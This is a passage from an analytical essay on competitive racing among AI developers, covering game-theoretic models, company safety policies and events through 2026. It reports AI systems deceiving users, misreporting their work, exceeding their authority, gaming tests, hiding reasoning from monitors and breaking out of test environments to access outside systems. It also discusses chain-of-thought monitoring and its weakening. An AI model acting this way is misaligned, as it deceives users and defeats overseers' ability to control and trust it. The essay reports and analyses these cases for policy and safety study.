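Above the cutoff, both companies would rather slow down together, but they may still end up racing. When both slow down, each loses some of its own growth, but its rival's AI also improves more slowly, which makes up for part of the loss. A company that slows down while its rival races gets no such offset, so it loses (1 − g)α. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. Beyond that point, a company in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because it is the leader's AI that creates the danger.

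With invented annual rates of α = 0.4, β = 0.3, r = 0.2 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs between the three regions are 5 and 20 percent a year.

| Hazard per year | Value if both pace (years of current profit) | Value if both race | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.7 | 8.3 | Only racing |
| 10% | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing and pacing |
| 30% | 6.7 | 2.5 | Only pacing |

The middle row is again a stag hunt. If each company expects the other to race, both will race, and each will be worth 5.0 years of profit instead of a possible 6.7.

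Fudenberg and Koh also allow the hazard to rise as capability gets further ahead of safety. The same cutoffs then apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing as valuable as it is under the varying one.

Faster safety progress makes restraint easier, because companies that pace then give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 1 and 4 percent. Safety research therefore allows more capable AI to be safe and also makes companies more willing to wait for safety progress.

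But pacing also depends on where the companies start. A pause doesn't remove the danger from AI that already exists, and if capability is far above the threshold, safety will take a long time to catch up. If the gap is large enough, the companies earn more by racing on, even at a hazard that would have made them pace if they had started at the threshold.

The two companies also know the hazard and the position of the threshold, whereas real developers know neither and disagree. With the rates above, a company that estimated the hazard at 2 percent would race, even if its rival estimated it at 10 percent and was ready to pace. The companies also care only about their own lost profits. If they cared about the harm to everyone else, they would pace at lower levels of danger.

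### Hidden progress

A developer can see its rivals' released models but not the stronger ones they may be using internally. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag between building a model and releasing it. A company that secretly returns to full speed builds a lead for the whole lag before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it can't undo the lead, so a company gains more by cheating when the lag is longer.

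Whatever the lag, pacing fails when the hazard is below the first cutoff and holds when it is above the second. Between the two, pacing holds only if the lag is short enough. With the rates used above, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 2.4 years at a hazard of 10 percent and about five months at 6 percent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal progress.

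This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams take more risks when they know each other's skill, but those teams choose their level of safety only once. Here, a company that sees its rival speed up can do the same, and that prospect discourages the rival from speeding up.

### When the rival is certain to go ahead

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes, much more bleakly, that a worse disaster would do nothing to deter the competitors. In the model, two competitors are close to deploying artificial general intelligence, and the first to do so takes the whole prize, V. The AI is aligned with probability π. If it isn't, both competitors lose D, whoever deployed it. Deployment costs I.

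The first developer to deploy can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I. The other can expect −(1 − π)D, because it gets none of the prize but still shares the disaster. The difference is πV − I, since the loss from the disaster cancels out. Being first is therefore better whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

Suppose V is 60, I is 10, D is 100 and the AI has an even chance of being aligned. Deploying first is worth −30 and coming second is worth −50, so a competitor prefers to deploy even though it expects a loss. If the disaster is ten times as bad, the payoffs fall to −480 and −500, but deploying first is still better by 20.

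Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes in which competitors deploy despite an expected loss. In this example it runs from a prize of 20, where being first becomes worthwhile, to a prize of 120, where deployment would break even. If D is 1,000, the region extends to 1,020.

The size of the disaster cancels out in this model, so evidence that a disaster would be worse could not delay deployment. Evidence that a disaster is more likely could, because if the chance that the AI is aligned falls from 50 to 10 percent, the prize must be above 100, rather than 20, for being first to be worthwhile.

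Fear can also speed up the race. If a competitor believes its own AI has a 60 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 50 percent, the harm from a disaster, D, no longer cancels out when it compares winning with losing. Being first has an extra benefit of 0.1 × D, which is 10 when D is 100 and 100 when D is 1,000. The more a developer fears disaster, the more it wants to beat a rival it considers careless.

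The comparison leaves out what happens if nobody deploys. In the example, both competitors would then get 0, which is better than −30. Tan omits this possibility because he assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy. He contrasts this with Abraham and colleagues' model, in which the countries can still choose whether to start. In the philosophy teacher's game, the size of the disaster also cancels out unless the rival might hold back.

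Tan's conclusions differ from Fudenberg and Koh's because they rest on different assumptions, and both can be right. In Tan's model, competitors make one irreversible deployment, and the loser gets nothing. Waiting changes neither the rival's plans nor the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies adjust their speed continually, and both keep earning profits. A company that slows down can persuade its rival to do the same, and a leader that slows down makes everyone safer while it stays ahead.

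Tan's model also leaves out how much a competitor would gain by waiting for later safety research. He assumes that AI is more likely to be aligned if developers spend longer on that research, but he compares first and second place at a single moment, when the chance of alignment is the same for both. His result is strongest when waiting is pointless because the rival is about to deploy.

Today's developers are closer to those in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because they release new models every few months, watch each other and share a growing market. Developers that expected a single system to decide everything would be closer to those in Tan's. The same companies could move from the first situation to the second as AI takes over more of its own development.

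Tan proposes changing the payoffs. One way is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize, as a windfall clause would. With a disaster cost of 100 in the example, the loser would need about 45 percent for both competitors to wait as long as is best for them jointly. Another way is to require a developer to post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The ideal deposit is twice D, which nobody could pay if D is the cost of global ruin, though Tan argues that smaller deposits would still help. He also warns that monitoring can slow the early part of a race but speed up the end, when a competitor learns that its rival is about to win.

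### How much faster a race goes than a common rule would allow

Gan estimates how much faster and more dangerous competition makes AI development in the scenario described earlier, which ends with AI that surpasses human scientists. Three companies each choose a fixed share of their computing power for capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any company wipes out what all three have at stake. Going slower gives safety research more time, but a company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning the commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies its odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

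The three racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule that set the same research share for all three, to maximise their combined payoff, would cut that share to 0.06 percent. The same progress would take 69 months, with a 5.8 percent chance of catastrophe. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

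The 75 percent is an assumption that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50 percent research share is also an input, because Gan adjusts the value of a head start until racing companies choose that share. The model can show what would make companies race this hard if the danger were this great, but not how dangerous AI is or how fast companies will go.

Under a shared rule, companies stop adding delay when one more month would reduce the cumulative hazard by less than 0.0025, which is the loss from receiving the rewards a month later. Racing companies stop at 0.083, a threshold 33 times as high. A company that delays alone loses 0.0025 from the wait and another 0.025 from its lower chance of winning the prize. Because it is only one of three sources of danger, its delay reduces the hazard by only a third as much as a delay by all three would. Its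 threshold is therefore three times its total loss of 0.0275, or about 0.083.

Two forces therefore keep the companies racing: the contest for the prize, and the hazard externality, which is the danger each company imposes on the others. Gan removes one at a time, first with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and then with 25 percent:

| | Research share (75% case) | Chance of catastrophe (75% case) | Research share (25% case) | Chance of catastrophe (25% case) |
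|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 33% | 3.1% | about 8% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 12% | 5.2% | about 10% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 5.8% | 0.72% | 3.8% |

In the 75 percent case, the companies almost stop their research when there is no contest. They fear the disaster, but they race because the prize outweighs that fear.

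The share of the added danger attributed to the contest depends on which force is removed first. The race is 69 percentage points more dangerous than the common rule. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of those points, or 91 percent. Removing the externality first eliminates 42 points, which leaves 27, or 39 percent, for the contest. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will hurry for a much smaller prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the added danger.

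In the 25 percent case, the common rule prevents much less harm, because the race is only 21 points more dangerous. The contest's average share falls to 44 percent, so the externality becomes the larger cause. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, impatience and the externality are enough to push research past 50 percent in the model, even without a contest. The finding that the prize drives the race therefore has little relevance for anyone who thinks the danger is that low.

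### Restraint, publication and audits

In the 75 percent case, if one of Gan's three companies cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow down only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the improvement from binding all three to the rule. With a smaller prize, the others might even speed up in response to a small cut.

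Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slower would not hold, because each company would gain by breaking it. He reaches this result partly because companies in his model choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't respond to a broken pledge by speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model they can, and this threat can make pacing last without a government. Whether real companies could keep such a pledge depends heavily on how soon they would notice a rival breaking it.

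In Gan's model, if every company publishes its capability findings immediately, they all slow down as much as they would under the common rule. None can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each company's research also advances everyone's AI, so each takes the full danger into account. Gan warns that real publication comes with delays, that companies would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. The danger in his model also comes only from misaligned AI, so it leaves out people who might use published methods to do harm.

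Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which doesn't limit the companies' speed. He finds that it would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from going faster. The accord's audits could reduce the danger by improving safety work, but the companies would use part of the improvement to go faster. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the companies kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the companies would raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent.

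If the audits led every company to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, the other 75 percent would go to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54 percent. A common rule with the same share for safety would reduce it to 4.1 percent. In the first case, companies would have no computing power left for customers, which is possible only because Gan leaves customer revenue out of their payoffs. Real companies need that revenue to pay for their computing power, so they probably could not speed up as much as those in the model.

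## What AI developers have done under competitive pressure

Only the companies' own record can show whether racing has made them less careful, since models show only how it might. The record is hard to interpret because companies cut safety work for many reasons. A test may turn out to be useless, or managers may decide that they used to be too cautious. Racing is the likely cause when a company shortens a safeguard, drops it or makes it conditional, cites a rival's move as the reason, and no other explanation fits better. If one of the newspaper editors stopped checking stories in the week the other paper started publishing earlier, and told her staff that this was why, that would be good evidence that competition was the cause. The evidence would be weaker if her only fact-checker had resigned the same week.

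Companies seldom put such a reason in writing, so this test will miss some real cases. It may also count some false ones, because managers can use a rival as an excuse for something they wanted to do anyway.

### From OpenAI's charter to the testing reports of 2025

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without enough time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI named no outside judge to decide whether a rival was close enough or careful enough to qualify. It still competes with the other frontier developers, but this doesn't prove that it broke the promise, since the condition may never have been met.

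Google's response to ChatGPT is a clearer case. OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, and the New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google also planned a "green lane" to speed up the reviews that check whether its products are fair and ethical. Competition is the better explanation for these changes, because they were part of a hurried response to ChatGPT. Google may also have learned from ChatGPT that the public would put up with a chatbot that made mistakes, which would be a respectable reason to relax. The dangers at the time were mostly false or offensive answers, far short of a catastrophe.

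Microsoft was in as much of a hurry. It added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". The New York Times later reported an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, said it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Some users soon got threats and declarations of love from the chatbot, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. The email is good evidence that Microsoft had a motive to rush, but it doesn't show that the company skipped any particular check, so the evidence is weaker than in Google's case.

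In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower reported cost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that his company would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. A rival had plainly changed OpenAI's schedule, but an earlier release is less safe only if the company also cuts its testing or safeguards. Altman's remark does not show whether OpenAI did so.

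In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed competition. The Decoder also noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for the most severe risks, suggests another explanation. According to the framework, advances in reasoning had let OpenAI improve its models with less new training, so it was releasing them more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. Experts would still do slower "deep dives" to check the results.

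Both explanations may be true. Automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, but they find only what their designers thought to look for, and testers need time to find unexpected problems. The reports are good evidence that testing became shorter, but weaker evidence that it became worse or that competition was the reason, because those claims rest on unnamed sources.

Late safety documents are even weaker evidence. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation some weeks later, so outsiders couldn't check Google's work when it mattered most. But a company can test on time and still publish late, and rushing to beat a rival is only one possible reason for a late report.

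### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which refers to competitors directly, covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and "Critical" when it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm. High models need strong safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development as well.

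Under a section on "marginal risk", OpenAI may lower these requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

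The reasoning behind the clause is that strict safeguards achieve much less when a rival's equally capable model has weak ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards block 95 percent of attempts to get help with a weapon. If no other model could help, lowering that figure to 60 percent would raise an attacker's chance of success from 5 to 40 percent. Now suppose a rival sells an equally capable model that blocks only 20 percent of attempts. An attacker who tries both models already succeeds 81 percent of the time, if one model's refusals don't depend on the other's. Lowering OpenAI's figure to 60 percent would raise this to 88 percent, an increase of 7 percentage points instead of 35.

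This argument works poorly when the danger comes from the AI itself, because a second dangerous model adds to the danger of the first. Suppose the rival's model has a 10 percent chance of escaping human control and causing a disaster, and weaker safeguards would raise the chance for OpenAI's model from 1 to 5 percent. The chance that at least one of them does so would rise from 10.9 to 14.5 percent, nearly as much as the four-point rise for OpenAI's model alone. OpenAI's first condition should rule out weaker safeguards in such a case, but OpenAI decides whether an increase is "meaningful".

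The third condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it still allows a large drop in safeguards. In the example, blocking 21 percent of attempts would keep OpenAI ahead of its rival. If several companies adopted the same clause, their safeguards could all end up only slightly stronger than those of the least careful company.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its safety advisers decide whether safeguards are enough for a release, they consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The framework doesn't apply the three conditions to that judgement.

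Critics objected as soon as OpenAI published the clause. Fortune (2025) reported their objections and a separate complaint that OpenAI had made testing for disinformation voluntary. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework's categories, saying that the risks of persuasion didn't fit the definition of severe harm and that it would handle them through its rules for models and its bans on political use. That change removed a required test, but OpenAI's reason had nothing to do with competitors.

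The clause about rivals meets more of the test because it makes a safeguard depend on a competitor's conduct. Still, it only permits OpenAI to relax the safeguard, and OpenAI presents it as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. The clause shows that OpenAI expected competitive pressure and decided in advance how far it might yield. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly for European law, keeps the *Preparedness Framework* in use.

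### Anthropic's changing promise to pause

Anthropic began with a firmer promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *I read every major AI lab’s safety plan*, an essay last updated in February 2025, compares the policy with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Under the policy, if a model in training developed capabilities that required stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. Training could then resume, even if Anthropic wasn't yet ready to release the model safely.

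The same essay points out a footnote in the policy that let Anthropic set its own requirements aside if it believed a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards. The essay says the other companies would probably do the same, and gives Anthropic some credit for admitting it. But the footnote weakened Anthropic's promise to stop just when a race would test it, because the company could keep going if its rivals weren't careful.

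In early 2026 Anthropic went further and overhauled the policy. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company felt that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors continued, according to Fortune (2026). The new policy commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts. Fortune concludes that Anthropic's own rules now constrain it significantly less.

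This is the strongest case in the record, because Anthropic loosened a central safety commitment and a senior executive gave competitors' progress as a reason. Anthropic denied that it had given in to market pressure and described the overhaul as a practical response to political and competitive changes.

Even if that is true, it doesn't rule out a race. Gan's model has two forces, and Anthropic denies only one of them, the contest for the prize. Kaplan's argument rests on the other, the danger that rivals create regardless of what Anthropic does. Someone who cared nothing for money could make the same argument and still develop AI faster than anyone would choose if everyone could stop together.

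Anthropic loosened a promise, which affects the safety of any particular model only indirectly. A company can have a strict rule for years without ever having to act on it, and it can also slow down without a rule, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it delayed training its next model. But a binding promise is most useful when it becomes hard to keep, and rivals have to believe it before they will slow down too.

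The older policies were also vague enough that a company could do less without violating them. *I read every major AI lab’s safety plan* describes them as plans to make a plan, because they seldom specified which test result would trigger which safeguard. If a policy doesn't define a failing score, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company under pressure has lowered its standard.

### What insiders said in 2026

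On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that neither was acting responsibly, Axios reported. He left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said he no longer had anything to gain by raising its valuation. This counters the common suspicion that people at AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, though he could still be mistaken.

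In a post supporting Coxon, Evan Hubinger acknowledged that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance of that happening within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem, though he believed it was trying its best.

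The two men largely agree about the danger but disagree about Anthropic's conduct. If Hubinger is right, Anthropic may lack a plan because the problem is hard, and a company with no competitors might lack one too. The lack of a plan is not by itself evidence that anyone neglected safety. Competition would still matter, because it reduces the time to find a plan.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) two days before Coxon's announcement. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards. He also wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, a promise similar to the kind Anthropic had loosened.

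One tool Pachocki worried about was chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI tries not to train this reasoning directly, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reported that the method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down. He didn't blame competition for this, but a company that keeps improving its models at full speed has less time to repair the monitoring or replace it.

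Pachocki wrote that OpenAI focuses on recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier. In the same passage, he wrote that he did not think greatly accelerating AI research was the right thing for the research community to do collectively, especially in the short term. This suggests he would prefer that all developers held back, but would not want OpenAI to be the only one.

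Another reason for Pachocki's priority is that he hopes automated researchers will help solve alignment. He also thinks defenders need powerful AI to protect people from other AI. His essay is direct evidence that the wish to stay at the frontier shapes what OpenAI works on, but it doesn't identify a safeguard that OpenAI gave up to stay there.

By late November, safety concerns at Anthropic and OpenAI had spread well beyond a few named people. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, found that employees at both companies feared their unreleased models were not safe enough to release. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some thought the problem could be fixed and others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether the companies should keep future models for internal use only.

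One of their technical concerns was that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests, can teach a capable model to cheat on the tests and get around its guardrails. Another was that models increasingly hide their reasoning, or give misleading explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that sources described tests in which the systems were difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control.

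Employees also told Axios that they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. Of their concerns, this one bears most directly on racing, but it has the least detail behind it. It is about future decisions, and Axios did not name the people who raised it. Two dozen sources can establish that a serious internal debate exists, but not how many of the companies' thousands of employees agree, since worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Inc. Russia points out that outsiders can't yet judge the scale of the danger because the companies keep the details of unreleased models secret.

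In response to the report, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

### What the companies did in 2026

Some of the year's events cannot be clearly attributed to the race. In February OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, whose job was to help ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The news came amid other warnings from AI insiders, and Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) credits it to the journalist Casey Newton. A company might close such a team because it was racing or because it was moving the same work elsewhere. Without a stated link to a competitor, the closure is weak evidence either way.

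A dispute with the US military shows more clearly how restraint can hurt a developer. After Anthropic refused some uses of its models on safety grounds, the Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics replied that its agreement still allowed broad military use, including surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic kept its limits, but they protected people only to the extent that OpenAI adopted similar ones, and other developers could see how quickly a rival had replaced Anthropic.

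The events of the summer and autumn mostly suggest the opposite, and they deserve the same scrutiny. A delay is good evidence of restraint if the company lost something by it, gave safety as the reason, and had a product that was otherwise ready to release.

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later it paused some model work, citing the Astra results and a July incident in which its AI agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Altman said the company had always promised to act if capabilities advanced faster than safety and alignment.

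Anthropic did not follow at once. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that a few days earlier, Anthropic had said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. It said these safeguards prevented the misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary. That may have been correct, but a company in a race would also have a reason to believe it. Its own models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests, and PBS reported that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails.

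OpenAI's pause delayed Astra only briefly. On 1 September the company rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to receive that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after the rating, less than four weeks after its first warning.

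The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI said that Astra required stronger safeguards during development and before release. Meanwhile, it was rewriting the framework because much of it dated from a time when the dangers were theoretical. That is a sensible reason to update a policy, but a company that revises its rules while deciding whether a valuable product complies with them has a strong interest in the result. The case shows how much depends on the company's judgement when the standard is unfinished. It doesn't show that racing lowered the standard, because nothing OpenAI said about Astra points to a competitor as the reason for its timing.

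In September OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models, after an AI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

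OpenAI's clearest act of restraint came on 28 September. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October for ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, but confirmed that day that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI's new model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse in alignment tests. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. She said it also exceeded its authority by going ahead without asking permission and sometimes turning to outside tools when this could be unsafe.

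Jain described a trade-off between these faults and what OpenAI calls laziness. A model that stops to ask at every obstacle is safer but less useful, while one that always works around obstacles will sometimes do something its user never wanted. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. This resembles the choice between speed and safety in the theoretical models, except that OpenAI chose not to sell the more useful model it had ready.

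The decision was commercially costly. OpenAI made it one day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched products, and it competes most directly with Anthropic for software developers as customers. Mint calls the decision a rare case of a major AI developer abandoning a release over safety.

Commercial interests could also explain OpenAI's caution. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions, and a badly behaved model could have hurt the company's reputation shortly before an expected sale of shares. Askell and colleagues would predict this caution, since companies have a reason to be careful about faults that customers can see. Such caution still protects people, but it may not extend to dangers customers never notice, such as a model that behaves well in ordinary use and badly when it detects an opportunity.

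When OpenAI shelved one model, it said it would work instead on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable, so shelving the model was not the same as slowing down. Its stricter requirements did affect its schedule, however. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI acknowledged in November that it had temporarily stopped training some systems and had introduced Control Room, a system that tracks the computing jobs models run inside the company and lets staff stop them quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards at each stage, from isolated research environments to monitoring after release.

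OpenAI slowed down alone several times within a few months, while its main rival was growing quickly. These actions count against the simplest account of the race, in which no company ever does this. They fit better with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leading company gains by slowing down once the danger is high enough, even if its rival does not. But OpenAI held back after its agents had attacked another company's systems and its tests had found deception. It is harder to say whether it would do the same in response to a forecast, before anything had gone wrong. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that how long and how strong such efforts are would depend partly on market pressures and partly on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment.

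Freedman also argued that the need to keep researchers favours caution. If enough of them care about safety, a company that ignores it will fall behind for lack of staff. He argued that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. The company had recently lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and several other senior people who had worked on safety.

### The claim that competition raises standards

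Anthropic has long argued that it can put competitive pressure to good use, a strategy Amodei (2026) calls a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The company tries to show that a developer can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety. If customers and researchers prefer the careful company, its rivals must become more careful to keep up.

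There is some evidence that good practices spread this way. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy, and credits Meta's framework with partly informing its criteria for deciding which dangers to track. *I read every major AI lab's safety plan* finds the same basic structure in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: tests for dangerous capabilities, thresholds, and stronger safeguards above them. In early 2025 DeepMind added a section on AI that might deceive its developers and promoted it as "industry-leading", which suggests that it expected some reward for being first.

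Commercial interest can also protect a safeguard directly. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users. According to Pachocki, the main purpose was to keep the reasoning free from pressure to look acceptable, so that monitors could rely on it. A secondary purpose was to prevent distillation, in which competitors catch up by training their own models on another model's outputs.

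This evidence is strongest for policies and reports, which are easy to copy. Demanding safeguards are a harder test of the theory, because a company that adopts one gives its rivals an advantage, and the record on these is mixed. OpenAI accepted the disadvantage of its pauses and of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but Anthropic, the company that most wanted to lead a race to the top, withdrew its strictest promise because others were pressing ahead.

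Amodei now accepts that commercial incentives can also drive a race to the bottom, and that setting a good example is not enough. In September 2026, he wrote that he had recently become convinced that companies must slow the growth of capabilities as well as invest in preventing harm, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do if they were more capable. He still presents pacing as part of the race to the top, and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not its rivals do the same. But he thinks limiting the speed of progress will require coordination across the industry.

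Critics doubt that the companies want such limits as much as they say. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote on X that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Mandatory audits would also apply to OpenAI's competitors, which would remove much of the disadvantage OpenAI says it faces when it acts alone. A company might still oppose a particular bill because it is badly written, or because rules that differ between states are hard to follow.

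Anthropic has committed to matching its competitors' safety efforts. OpenAI has committed, if it ever uses its clause, to staying more protective than the competitor that triggered it. How much these promises require depends on what rivals do. A promise to match competitors spreads an improvement when one of them adopts a better safeguard, but it requires very little when none of them does.

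## How far the comparison with weapons programmes holds

Governments, like companies, justify speed by pointing to a rival. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members voted to approve. The original Manhattan Project was the secret American programme, with British help, that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. For AI, the Commission wanted multiyear government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority rating in defence procurement for the supplies they need. In March 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project", as Nolan reported in *Former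 Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025).

Critics of racing use the same history as a warning. Between them, supporters and critics draw four claims from it: that fear of a rival drives the work, that the work continues after the reason for it has gone, that the builders may be accepting a small risk of destroying the world, and that the winner gains a lasting military advantage. Any of these could be true of AI without the others.

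### Fear of a rival

In 1939 physicists including Leo Szilard, a refugee from Hitler's Europe, warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked on the bomb in Britain and then at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, wanted a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. He soon came to doubt that Germany would get there first, because the Americans were taking so long even with their resources. But he kept working because, as the biographical study *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him, he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut".

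In 1942, Germany gave up trying to build an atomic bomb for use in the war. The Allies found good evidence of this only in November 1944, when an intelligence mission called Alsos searched the papers of German physicists in newly captured Strasbourg, so for more than two years they had been racing a rival that had dropped out. Their fear of a German bomb was not unreasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission, some of the world's best physicists still worked in Germany, and coming second to Hitler could have been disastrous.

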